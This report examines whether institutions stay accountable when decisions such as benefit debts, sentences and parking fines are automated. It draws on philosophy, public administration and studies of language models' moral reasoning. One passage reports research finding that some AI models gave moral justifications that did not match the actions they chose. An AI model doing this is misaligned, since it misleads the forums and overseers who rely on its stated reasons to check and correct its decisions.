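# Whether accountable institutions need human judgement and moral reflection when decisions are automated

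## What accountability, judgement and automation mean

Public bodies and companies increasingly use automated systems to decide such things as whether a family receives a benefit, a customer keeps an account or a taxpayer owes a debt. Accountability is, roughly, the requirement that those who hold power answer to others for how they use it. Until recently, whoever had to answer for such a decision could usually point to an official who had thought about it. Automation can remove that official. Philosophers, lawyers and scholars of public administration disagree about whether an institution can still be accountable without one, partly because they use the same words for different things.

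In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency uses a system to compare the income claimants report with their tax records. The tax record of one claimant, a part-time care worker, shows a payment of £1,900 in March. The system counts the whole sum as income for March, although it was back pay for the previous autumn, before she claimed any benefit. It calculates that the agency has overpaid her by £640 and sends her a notice demanding the money within 28 days. No official has opened her file or read the notice. This is a solely automated decision, meaning a decision about a person in which no human has meaningful influence on the outcome.

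### Accountability as a relation, and accountability as blame

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens gives an influential definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, which may be an official or a whole organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The forum must be a specific person or body, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist.

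Suppose the care worker appeals to a tribunal. The agency is then the actor and the tribunal the forum. The agency must first tell the tribunal which records it compared, which rule it applied, and why it thinks the rule allows it to count back pay in the month of payment. The tribunal may then ask why nobody built in a check on the period that the wages covered. It then passes judgement, perhaps that the notice was wrong, and consequences may follow, such as cancellation of the debt. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress for people, and because a forum can also approve or reward. He insists that consequences be possible, since otherwise the agency is merely supplying information.

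None of these steps requires an official to have considered the care worker's circumstances before the notice went out. But Bovens developed the definition to study the institutions of the European Union, and it would be a mistake to read a position on automation into it. The requirement that the agency *justify* its conduct is also harder to apply here. Its representative can give the reasons for the rule, but nobody had reasons for applying it to this woman at the time, so the representative must put them together after the appeal arrives. Much of the rest of the debate is about whether such a justification is good enough.

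Forums also have to decide whom to call to account, because many people contribute to what an organisation does. Bovens describes four options: the organisation itself, its head on behalf of everyone, any member on behalf of the whole, or each official for his or her own part. Courts often choose the organisation, which spares them from working out which officials met the criteria for responsibility. That approach suits the debt notice well. But Bovens thinks the individual strategy is morally far more adequate once a forum starts imposing penalties, and that strategy is hard to apply here because no individual did anything about this particular claimant. The individuals who contributed did so earlier, when they wrote the back-pay rule, chose the tax data and agreed that notices could go out unread.

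In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her account for machine learning. On that account, people are accountable when they step forward to answer for harms for which they are blameworthy. Her notion of blame comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Kari Gwen Coleman sets out his analysis of fault in the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. The analysis has three conditions: the act caused the harm; the agent was at fault, having intentionally or negligently made harm unduly likely; and the harm was of the kind that the act made likely.

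With computers, these conditions typically apply to different people, with a programmer at fault and a user setting off the harm. In the case of the debt notice, there is not even a user. Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability, and each matches something the agency might tell the care worker: that too many people worked on the system to single anyone out (many hands), that all software contains errors (bugs), that the computer made the decision (the computer as scapegoat), or that the supplier owns the program but its licence disclaims responsibility for how well it works (ownership without liability).

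On Bovens's account, the agency must send someone to the tribunal who can explain the notice, take questions and accept the result. That person could be a lawyer who has only just learned of the system. Nissenbaum's account instead requires a person whose own faulty conduct contributed to the harm, and who admits this.

It is debatable how strict her demand is. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman (2021) reads her as holding that responsibility is sufficient but not necessary to ground a demand for an account, since people also answer for their subordinates, pets and machines. On this reading, the agency answers for its software much as an owner answers for a dog. Cooper and colleagues treat the two accounts as complementary. For them, blame helps determine who should be the actor, and harm helps determine who belongs in the forum.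 An accountable actor may be someone who has no direct responsibility for the harm but has the money, position or knowledge to answer for it. The moral account therefore gives only limited support to the idea that somebody must have thought about each case, because the fault it requires may lie in the design. From here on, this report uses "accountability" in Bovens's sense and refers to blame separately.

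### Neighbouring terms

*Responsibility* concerns the link between a person and an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) lists three conditions on which most analyses agree: a causal connection with some control over the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. A tribunal can call the agency to account before anyone knows whether a person meets these conditions. Perhaps nobody does, a problem known as the responsibility gap. Lechterman notes that some philosophers think nobody can be accountable without first being responsible. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, by contrast, argue that a program can be accountable without being responsible, because people can correct or delete it. The philosopher Deborah Johnson objects that this draws attention away from the people who build and deploy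 programs. Bovens's definition raises another objection, because deleting the agency's program may prevent the next wrong notice, but the agency still owes the care worker an explanation.

*Liability* means having to pay or suffer a penalty. If a court orders the agency to refund the £640 with interest, and the agency pays without telling anyone why its system ignored the dates, the agency has been held liable but has shown very little accountability. Nissenbaum wanted to keep the two separate because once a court has found someone to pay, everyone else can feel excused. She thought everyone connected with an outcome should have to answer for it.

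*Transparency* is the availability of information. The agency could publish its entire source code and still have no duty to discuss it with anybody. Bovens considers openness an important precondition of accountability but not sufficient for it, because openness need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum.

An institution can also be accountable to one forum and not to another. Lechterman cites the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, who found the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The benefits agency might likewise report to its ministry every month on the debts it recovers, but give the care worker no one to ask.

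*Deliberate judgement* is a person's conscious weighing of facts and reasons before reaching a conclusion. An official would exercise it by looking at the payslip, noticing the autumn dates and working out whether the rule covers back pay. *Moral reflection* is asking whether a rule, aim or outcome is right, and being able to act on the answer. The same official might find that the rule does cover back pay and then wonder whether the agency ought to take £640 from someone when the only irregularity was that their employer paid late. An official can judge carefully without ever reflecting in this sense. Wondering whether the outcome is right also doesn't meet the definition if the official can neither stop the notice nor send the question to someone who can.

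### Four degrees of automation

"Automated decision" covers several arrangements, which differ in when a person can intervene.

| Degree | What happens to the overpayment | When a person can judge the case |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The system flags the mismatch and an official decides whether to send a notice | Before the notice |
| Default with override | The system prepares a notice, which goes out unless an official stops it | Before the notice, if an official looks |
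| Automatic decision with appeal | The notice goes out unread and an official reconsiders it if the claimant objects | Afterwards, for those who object |
| Automatic decision with automated review | The notice goes out unread and a second program deals with the objection | At no stage inside the agency |

Advice and default with override both place a human in the loop, which means a person must approve the output, or can change it, before it takes effect. Computer scientists draw a related distinction between open-loop systems, which recommend a course of action to a user, and closed-loop systems, which make decisions and act on them without human oversight. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes this distinction from Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn.

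A decision process may be more automated in practice than it is officially. If an official approves every flagged case without opening a file, the agency is making solely automated decisions, even if it describes the system as advisory. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, can have a similar effect when officials do open the files.

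Automating review changes the forum as well as the actor. The care worker's best evidence is a letter from her employer. *Responsibility and automated decision making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out that a computer can process only the kinds of data it is equipped to receive. If the reviewing program has no field for the period in which someone earned her wages, the letter makes no difference, however clear it is. She may still be able to go to court, and whether this arrangement counts as accountable depends a good deal on whether a person sits in some later forum.

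### Two claims about human reflection

People who say that accountability needs human reflection may be making either of two claims. The *constitutive* claim is that there is no accountability without human reflection, so whatever the agency tells the tribunal about a notice nobody considered, it is not giving an account in the full sense. The *instrumental* claim is that human reflection makes institutions more accountable in practice, for instance because officials who read files catch mistakes and can explain them later. Bovens makes the same distinction about transparency, which he calls instrumental for accountability but not constitutive of it. This does not settle whether reflection is constitutive, but it shows that something can be very useful to accountability without being part of it.

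The constitutive claim is about what accountability is, so no experiment could refute it. Its defenders have to show that some element of accountability, most plausibly justification, cannot exist unless a person has weighed reasons. Its critics can look for a counterexample, a case in which an institution explains an automated decision, answers questions about it and bears the consequences, and its accountability seems complete. Court rulings on whether a valid decision needs a human mental process are relevant, but a ruling establishes the law of one jurisdiction and does not settle what accountability is.

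The instrumental claim is empirical. One could test it by comparing similar agencies, or one agency before and after it automated, on how many wrong notices go out, how quickly staff correct them, how many claimants get an explanation that a tribunal accepts, and whether the agency changes its rules when it loses a case. Experiments on people who review automated outputs are also relevant.

Neither claim entails the other. Reflection might be the best safeguard available even if it is no part of accountability. It might also be essential to accountability even if the usual way of supplying it, having an official approve a long queue of decisions, achieves almost nothing. Adding that official could even do harm if he becomes a moral crumple zone, the person who takes the blame for a failure he had no real control over.

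### Judgement about cases and judgement about systems

Both claims are vague until one says what the reflection is about. *Case-level judgement* is a person's deliberate judgement on one case, before the decision takes effect or on review. *System-level judgement* is people's deliberate judgement about the rules, design, limits and monitoring of a system that decides many cases. In the example, nobody exercised case-level judgement on the care worker's notice, but somebody may well have exercised system-level judgement by deciding how to treat irregular payments, how large a mismatch should trigger a notice, and how many notices staff should check each month. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that the designers of such a system settle in advance how it will decide, and rarely see what happens to the people it decides about.

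Earlier philosophers drew similar distinctions. In 1999 Arthur Kuflik separated the ability to override a computer case by case from the ability to override it through periodic reviews. He argued that people should not wholly give up oversight, and he looked to ordinary dealings with experts, such as those between patients and doctors, for guidance on how to balance the two. In 1979 James Moor had argued that people should test, for each kind of decision, whether a computer is competent and what follows from letting it decide. His one exception was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. On this view, the agency could let a program match records if it did so well, but people would have to decide how hard the state should pursue small debts from poor claimants. Moor's exception therefore preserves moral reflection about the system as a whole,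 while the case for human judgement in individual decisions depends on the evidence.

There are three main views. Some writers hold that a person must judge each decision that seriously affects someone, because only a person can take in what the care worker says and answer to her for the result. Others, drawing on the theory of institutions, care less about any single notice and hold that an agency stays accountable only while it employs officials who can recognise a wrong rule and refuse to apply it. A third group rejects the requirement of human judgement in each case. They hold that the agency can be fully accountable for a notice no official has read, provided that people have judged the system with care, can explain it to a forum, and must correct the notice when the forum finds it wrong.

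## The case that a person must judge each decision

The strictest view of automated decisions is that a person must judge each decision that seriously affects someone. Philosophers have defended this view by arguing that machines do not understand what they decide, that machines cannot act for moral reasons, and that people owe one another something no machine can give. Two hypothetical cases help show how far these arguments apply.

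In one case, a 23-year-old man has pleaded guilty to burglary. Since his arrest, he has become the only carer for his younger sister. The law allows anything from a community sentence to four years in prison, and a program sets his sentence at 18 months. In the other, a driver overstayed her paid time in a council car park by 40 minutes. A camera records her number plate, and a program finds her address and posts her a £50 fine.

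Suppose also that experienced judges would have chosen 18 months, and that the fine follows the council's rules. Without that assumption, the arguments would be easier to make, but they would depend on machines making mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) accept that people can catch errors that machines miss, but expect this defence of human judgement to weaken as technology improves. A more lasting argument must explain what is wrong with the burglar's sentence even though it is the right length.

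### Calculation and judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing in a 1976 book. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short account of the book, describes deciding as a computation that people can ultimately program. Choosing is the product of judgement, which can also consider non-mathematical factors such as emotions. Weizenbaum thought computers would always lack compassion and wisdom. If important decisions about people call for choice, and computers can only decide, people should never leave such decisions to computers.

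Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes Weizenbaum's view that, however intelligent machines become, some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans". He was willing to consider a computer with a sense of itself "a kind of animal", but he still did not want it to make human choices. His argument is weakest where it moves from important decisions to individual ones. A legislature could show compassion by writing a rule that keeps sole carers out of prison, and a program could then apply it. Weizenbaum would need a further reason why the burglar's sentencing must also involve compassion.

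The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith updated the argument for machine learning. In *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, Smith (2019) accepts that AI systems can learn and can beat people at sophisticated games, but denies that they have judgement. In the summary of a talk, *Reckoning and Judgment*, he credits them instead with "reckoning", the calculative rationality at which computers excel, and he applies the word both to systems that learn from data and to older ones. The University of Toronto's summary of his 2019 book on the subject describes judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action.

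Smith and Weizenbaum do not quite agree about what machines lack. Weizenbaum emphasises emotions, while Smith describes judgement as "dispassionate". Smith would object to the burglar's sentence because the program produced a number from a file without any commitment to getting the man's situation right, not because it felt no pity.

This standard may be too high for the purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023), a review essay on Smith's book and another, calls his conception of judgement highly idealised. The essay argues that it may be a good standard for intelligence but tells us less than Smith suggests about when and how to use AI. The essay also points out that people worried about calculation displacing judgement long before AI. An official who reads a penalty off a printed chart is also reckoning. Smith's argument therefore needs an extra premise, that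 the decision in question requires judgement in his sense and not just reckoning.

That premise is plausible for the burglar, because the law leaves open how much his sister's care should count, and somebody has to decide. It is much less plausible for the driver. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, draws a distinction that can separate the two cases. Original decisions, such as a sport's governing body writing its rules, require independent thinking, while derivative decisions, such as a referee's, implement what others have already decided. She would keep computers out of original decisions because they cannot grasp moral reasons, which she thinks requires consciousness and experience of pleasure and pain. But she sees good reasons to let them make derivative decisions.

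The parking fine is clearly derivative, since the council made the original decision when it set the charges. But Alrawashdeh also classes judges' decisions as derivative, which would allow a program to sentence the burglar. That conclusion seems too quick when the law allows anything from a community sentence to four years in prison. She accepts that many decisions are partly original and partly derivative, and sentencing looks like one of them. The argument from understanding therefore applies only to the extent that officials have discretion, the lawful freedom to choose between outcomes.

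### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, developed two objections to weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Both apply to other grave decisions.

The first claim is that nobody can codify morality. However long a set of rules is, an agent following it must sometimes judge whether a rule applies and what to do when rules conflict. The three philosophers point out that writers with very different moral theories accept this. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that no one could write rules of conduct that needed no exceptions. W. D. Ross, who believed in a plurality of duties, thought that a person whose duties conflict can only study the situation until he forms a considered opinion.

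On their account, moral judgement requires at least one of several abilities: adjusting general principles and intuitions about cases until they fit together, perceiving certain facts as moral considerations, moral imagination, or having moral experiences with a particular felt character. They hold that machines cannot have any of these, even in principle. If grave decisions require moral judgement, a machine is not fit to make them.

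The point about rules applies to parking too. Suppose the driver overstayed because her passenger collapsed and she went with him in the ambulance. The council can add an exception for medical emergencies, but the next driver may have stayed to look after a lost child, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. Cases that can't be fully written into rules therefore arise everywhere, and the burglar's case differs mainly in how much harm a mistake would do.

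The codification argument is vulnerable because developers no longer have to write the rules down. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) recall that researchers widely expected moral understanding in AI to require either a moral theory written in code, or some way of learning values from people's preferences or imitating human moral learning. Training on internet text, followed by instruction and human feedback, turned out to be enough for at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning. If a system can learn from examples how people treat exceptions, it may handle them correctly even though nobody can list them.

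The other objection would hold even if a machine made every decision correctly. Purves and colleagues argue that to act for a reason, an agent must have something like a belief that the reason counts in favour of the act, and that machines have no such attitudes. They compare autonomous weapons with two soldiers. One is a racist who kills only legitimate targets but does so out of hatred, and the other is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to war, and more uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy. If it matters that people who make grave decisions act for the right reasons, and a machine cannot do so, there is a moral reason not to let the machine decide.

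Similarly, something has gone wrong if a judge gives the burglar 18 months because he dislikes the man's accent, even if 18 months is the right sentence. One might object that a judge's private motives do not matter because he acts for the state. Purves and colleagues consider this objection in the case of soldiers, and answer that a police officer's intentions still matter when we assess what she does, even if she is only doing her duty.

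But the program is more like the sociopath than the racist judge, because it acts for no reason rather than a bad one. Unease about the sociopath seems to depend on the stakes. Few drivers would mind if the traffic warden who wrote their ticket felt nothing. Jenkins and Purves (2016) do extend the worry to civilian life in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*. The morally significant decisions they say people will hand to robots include how to distribute benefits and burdens, and a parking fine is a small burden.

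One objection is that a right outcome may matter more than the reasons behind it, and Purves and colleagues concede much of this. They say their reason against letting machines make life-and-death decisions always applies but can be outweighed, for example if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. They give the example of a landmine that can tell combatants from civilians. Unlike an ordinary mine, it chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. It may still be an improvement, because ordinary mines kill combatants and civilians alike.

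The same weighing applies to sentencing. Suppose judges impose a seriously unjust sentence on 80 of every 1,000 defendants and a program does so on 30. A state that kept its judges for the sake of their reasons would be accepting 50 more unjust sentences for every 1,000 defendants, and it would be hard to defend that choice to the people who received them.

The argument about reasons comes closest of these arguments to supporting the constitutive claim about accountability. A judge can state the considerations that led him to a sentence of 18 months, but a ministry that runs a sentencing program, like the agency that sent the care worker her notice, can only put its reasons together afterwards. The constitutive claim depends on whether a forum needs the actual reason or only a good one that stands up to questioning.

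### How well language models handle moral cases

If machines were incapable of moral judgement, one would expect them to do badly on moral problems nobody had prepared them for. Researchers have begun to test this on large language models, the systems behind current chatbots.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, ran two experiments with six models. In the first, the models and members of the public identified the morally relevant features of 12 moral stories from published collections, weighted those features, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five tasks, and several did better. GPT-4o did best at identifying the relevant features. Its score implies that assessors would prefer its answer to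 the human one about 58% of the time.

The researchers used 12 unpublished stories for the second experiment, removed morally loaded words and placed the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant facts. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win only about 41% of comparisons. The models did no worse than people at attaching reasons to the features they had found or at reaching a clear conclusion. The researchers also tested professional philosophers, who did no better than the lay people.

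The burglar's case requires this ability to notice what matters, because his sister may appear in a single line of a long probation report. But the findings do not apply directly to courts. The researchers deliberately left out legal and institutional questions, they chose the best of several human answers to each story, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from a larger test, *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios, with more than 23,000 points that experts thought a good analysis should include or avoid. On a sample of 100 cases, three leading models scored 68% to 72% with open-ended answers. Zhu and Lazar thought the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written checklists while the models had written essays. When they asked the same models to write checklists,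 these covered 84% to 89% of what was in the philosophers' checklists.

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. After they had those criteria rewritten, the average score of 13 models on all 500 public cases rose from 70.9 to 89.3. They conclude that the models are much better at moral reasoning than the original scores indicated.

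This is good evidence that models can list the considerations relevant to a case, but weaker evidence that they can judge it. Even a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, captured 81% of the philosophers' points in its checklists, although its open-ended answers scored only 54%. Listing seems to be easier than judging, because a checklist can include both the sister's need for care and the victim's loss without settling how much either should count. Other models also did much of the marking, and GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, proposed the rewritten criteria. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method cannot properly test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it. They also cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

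It would be a serious problem for accountability if a model's stated reasons did not match its recommendation. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that nearly all their moral language was of the principled kind that psychologists place at the highest stages of moral development, regardless of the model's size, its design or how it was prompted. Some of the models gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. If the burglar's sentence came from such a model, an appeal court might read an eloquent passage on proportionality that had nothing to do with why the sentence was 18 months. People rationalise too, and a study of models alone cannot establish that machines do it more.

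There is no agreement on what counts as evidence of understanding. Julia Haas and colleagues, in a 2026 roadmap for evaluating moral competence, distinguish producing acceptable answers from producing them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes their "facsimile problem": a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related difficulty from the same roadmap, that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no standpoint of its own. These difficulties bear directly on Smith's view that judgement rests on commitment. A model that changes its verdict when someone rewords the question is probably not committed to anything, but never changing it would not prove commitment, since the model might merely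 be consistent.

One way around the problem is to examine the justification for a decision instead of the mind behind it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes a proposal by Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert to assess moral competence by whether a policy's justification survives critical scrutiny. A tribunal does something similar when it questions an agency.

Better results would weaken the claim that only people can deal with cases that rule-makers did not foresee, but not the claim that machines cannot act for moral reasons. Purves and colleagues make that second claim even for a machine that always does the right thing. Zhu and Lazar also say that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

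### What decision-makers owe the person

Some philosophers object to automating decisions because of how it affects the relationship between the person who decides and the person who has to live with the decision. Their arguments do not depend on how well a machine reasons.

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, builds on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect in 1977, the respect that people deserve simply as human moral agents. She argues that people deserve this respect from anyone who makes a life-changing decision about them, especially where a role such as judge or doctor already creates duties towards them. This respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight", by which she means endorsing the judgement for this particular person while aware of what it will do to their life. Because a machine cannot take up that responsibility, letting one decide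 denies the person respect, even if human experts would all have agreed with the result.

On this view, the burglar should have a judge who understands that an 18-month sentence will keep him away from his sister for that long, and who imposes it anyway. Susienka doubts that having a judge approve the program's output would be enough, because she thinks psychological and institutional pressure would make judges reluctant to override it. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that people in this position can become moral crumple zones. She also argues that handing over grave decisions degrades the decision-makers, who lose the habit of asking whether the laws they apply are right.

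She applies her argument to at least some high-stakes cases, not to parking fines, and would leave the boundary to public debate. The gap she describes remains even when a decision is correct and everyone knows who would answer for a mistake, so her argument is not chiefly about accountability. On her account, a justice ministry would still have failed the burglar even if it explained his sentence to an appeal court, took questions and accepted the court's ruling.

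The weak point is the assumption that respect has to come from whoever decides. Susienka allows that some people may prefer a machine, for instance if judges in their country have a history of bias against people like them. It is hard to argue that respect for such a defendant requires a human judge. She also allows that automation may sometimes be the best option all things considered, in which case the lack of respect is a real objection but not a decisive one.

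A duty of consideration is less demanding. On this view, a decision-maker owes it to anyone the decision seriously affects to take their situation into account. Only a being that can attend to reasons can do this, so a program that merely processes a person's data does not fulfil the duty. Nobody has to face the burglar or convey any attitude to him, so a judge who read the papers alone in her office would have done enough. Susienka makes a similar point when she objects that statistical predictions describe people who resemble her in certain respects, when she deserves a judgement about her own case.

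Critics can reply that overloaded officials often give no consideration either. A judge who must hear 40 guilty pleas in three and a half hours has about five minutes for each. This does not refute the duty, since the right response may be to appoint more judges, but it does mean that automation takes little away from a defendant who would have received five minutes of a tired person's attention. If a program handled parking fines and the judge could then spend an hour on a burglary case, people might receive more consideration overall. Defenders of the duty also have to say how much attention it requires, because otherwise a hurried official could claim to meet it just by opening the file.

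Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their case on democracy instead. They argue that people who make decisions in a democracy should be subject to the same kind of decision themselves, so that the roles could in principle always be reversed. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, which makes judgement a form of self-rule. They conclude that a program should not judge because it will never stand trial, and suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

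In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role reversal makes mercy easier. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. The burglar's 18 months, for example, may be exactly what he deserves, but a judge who could imagine being in his place might still give him less so that he can look after his sister.

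The ideal of role reversal seems too strict in the driver's case. The program that fined her can't be fined itself, but few people would call the fine undemocratic. The councillors who set the charges can be fined, and perhaps that is enough. The same could be true of sentencing if the legislators who approved the program were subject to it themselves, in which case the ideal would support system-level judgement. Human judges also meet the ideal only in a rather formal sense, since they are subject to the same criminal law as the burglar but few are likely to be in his position.

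Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes a similar point in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He accepts that role reversal may be necessary while judges are human, but argues that it serves further ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve by other means. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would then have to show that role reversal matters in itself, or that machines cannot achieve some end it serves, such as mercy.

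Respect, consideration and mercy might all come later, at a hearing after the automated decision. This works well for the driver, who writes to the council about her passenger's collapse. An official reads the letter and cancels the fine, and she has lost only a little time and postage. A person still judges the individual case when a hearing is held on request, but only for those who ask. A later hearing is a poor substitute for the burglar if he is already in prison when the judge first reads his file, because no ruling can give him back those weeks or undo what they did to his sister. A hearing before the sentence took effect would avoid that harm. But a judge who started from the program's 18 months, and needed grounds to depart from it, might consider him less freely than one who started from the facts.

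## The case that institutions depend on officials who can reflect and refuse

A hearing after an automated decision helps only the people who ask for one. If a benefits agency's system wrongly treats back pay as current income, every claimant whose employer paid late may get the same notice as the care worker, and many will pay without objecting. Scholars concerned with the institution as a whole could accept a program deciding most cases, as long as the agency keeps officials who can recognise such harm and act on it.

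### Weber's official and Lipsky's

The sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the classic account of how rules and offices make officials answerable. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) describes his ideal type as a hierarchy of professional, disciplined public servants who owe their posts to merit and apply rules impersonally. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber explained that people obey such officials because they believe in the validity of the law and in the competence of those who act under rationally created rules. Under this arrangement, people can also trace a decision. A claimant who receives a demand for £640 can ask which office sent it and which rule allowed it, and a superior can check the answer.

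Weber (1925), in *Bureaucracy*, thought that a bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", meaning the more it keeps love, hatred and everything else that escapes calculation out of official business. By that description, a computer would make an ideal official. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, write that Weber's civil servant carries out a superior's order as if he agreed with it, and in exchange takes little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. He may object to an order he thinks wrong, but must obey if his superior insists. Weber therefore explains why an institution needs identifiable offices, but not why it would want the people in them to refuse anything.

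In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky examined public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what those citizens receive. He argued that their decisions, routines and ways of coping with pressure effectively become public policy. A legislature may order an agency to recover all overpayments, but if clerks never have time to chase debts below £100, the real policy has a £100 threshold. Nobody voted for that threshold, so Lipsky's finding is a problem for accountability as well as a reason to take officials seriously. *Street-level bureaucracy and public accountability* (2007) qualifies his picture of autonomous workers, since they also operate in a network of relations that varies between settings.

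In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), the political theorist Bernardo Zacka treated these officials as moral agents and described how the job's pressures can push them towards indifference, strict enforcement, or caring for clients at the expense of everything else. According to Schmitz and Bryson, he argues that an institution benefits from staff with different moral dispositions because they correct and complement one another. A clerk who suspects everyone and one who believes every excuse will both make mistakes, but they may argue about a case and notice what each has missed.

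Better software weakens Lipsky's defence of discretion more than Zacka's. Lipsky thought officials needed discretion because nobody could write instructions for every case, and that reason weakens as programs handle more kinds of case. Zacka values disagreement among staff, which better software does not replace and which an agency removes when it installs the same program in every office. Schmitz and Bryson cite the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who compares AI systems to Zacka's indifferent official. They think even this comparison may be too optimistic, since a system may favour the interests of the company that supplies it.

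### Where discretion goes when agencies automate

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe the automation of two Dutch agencies, one of which awarded student grants. In its early decades, the ministry treated a grant as a favour, and officials, who often knew the students personally, had great freedom to decide how much each should get. In the mid-1960s, the agency began using computers to store information and print decisions. Automating one step forced it to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposed decision.

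A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail. Staff typed in the students' forms, the computer decided each application, and a person assessed it only if the student objected. From about 1996 the agency began to do without the typists too. Applicants entered their own data, the system used other agencies' records, such as the tax authority's, and the remaining staff mostly maintained and connected systems.

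| Stage | Who decides on the grant | Where discretion lies |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level | An official who may know the student | With that official, subject to a superior's signature |
| Screen-level | An official who accepts the computer's proposal, and later the computer | A little with officials, the rest in detailed law and software |
| System-level | The computer, using linked records | With system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts |

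Traffic fines changed faster. Before 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge could consider why the driver had been in a hurry. Afterwards, cameras photographed number plates and a central agency's computer sent out fixed fines. Under the new law, nobody could lower a fine because a road sign was missing, as prosecutors had once been able to do.

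The designers of a system-level agency's software still have discretion, because legal terms are vague and a program needs exact definitions. The designers of the student finance system had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. A designer's misreading affects every student, not just those whose files a single clerk handles. Bovens and Zouridis therefore regard designing such systems as a form of legislation, for which designers should answer to parliament. The court's ruling also suggests that a court can hold an agency to account for a designer's choice even if no caseworker has looked at anyone's file.

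Having officials rely on a computer may be worse than either automating decisions fully or leaving them to officials alone. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system gave only partial support and officials trusted it too much. The research concerned programs applying detailed legal rules, so it is weak evidence of how a machine would apply a broad standard such as fairness.

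### Noticing, complaining and learning

Defenders of reflective officials say that such officials notice cases the rules did not foresee, pass complaints to their superiors, help the organisation learn, and refuse unlawful or cruel orders.

A clerk who opened the care worker's file might notice, even without being told to check, that she had earned the money in the autumn. Bovens and Zouridis warn that facts like this tend to get lost when an agency digitises its work. Kilov and colleagues' mixed results with language models weaken the claim that only people can notice such facts, but do not refute it. But noticing a fact helps only if someone can act on it, and the Dutch prosecutor who saw that a road sign was missing lacked that power.

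Officials can also tell their managers what claimants are complaining about. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former investment bank analyst, describes what happens when nobody does this. He uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement, such as a rule book or a computer system, that breaks the link between the people who make decisions and the people who suffer them. Suppose the care worker phones the agency and reaches a man who can see the debt on his screen but can neither change it nor report it. He can truthfully tell her that he didn't make the decision. The managers who chose the rule escape blame, but they miss the information they would need to correct it. Hiring more people to answer the phones would not help unless some of them had the power to change a debt or report it.

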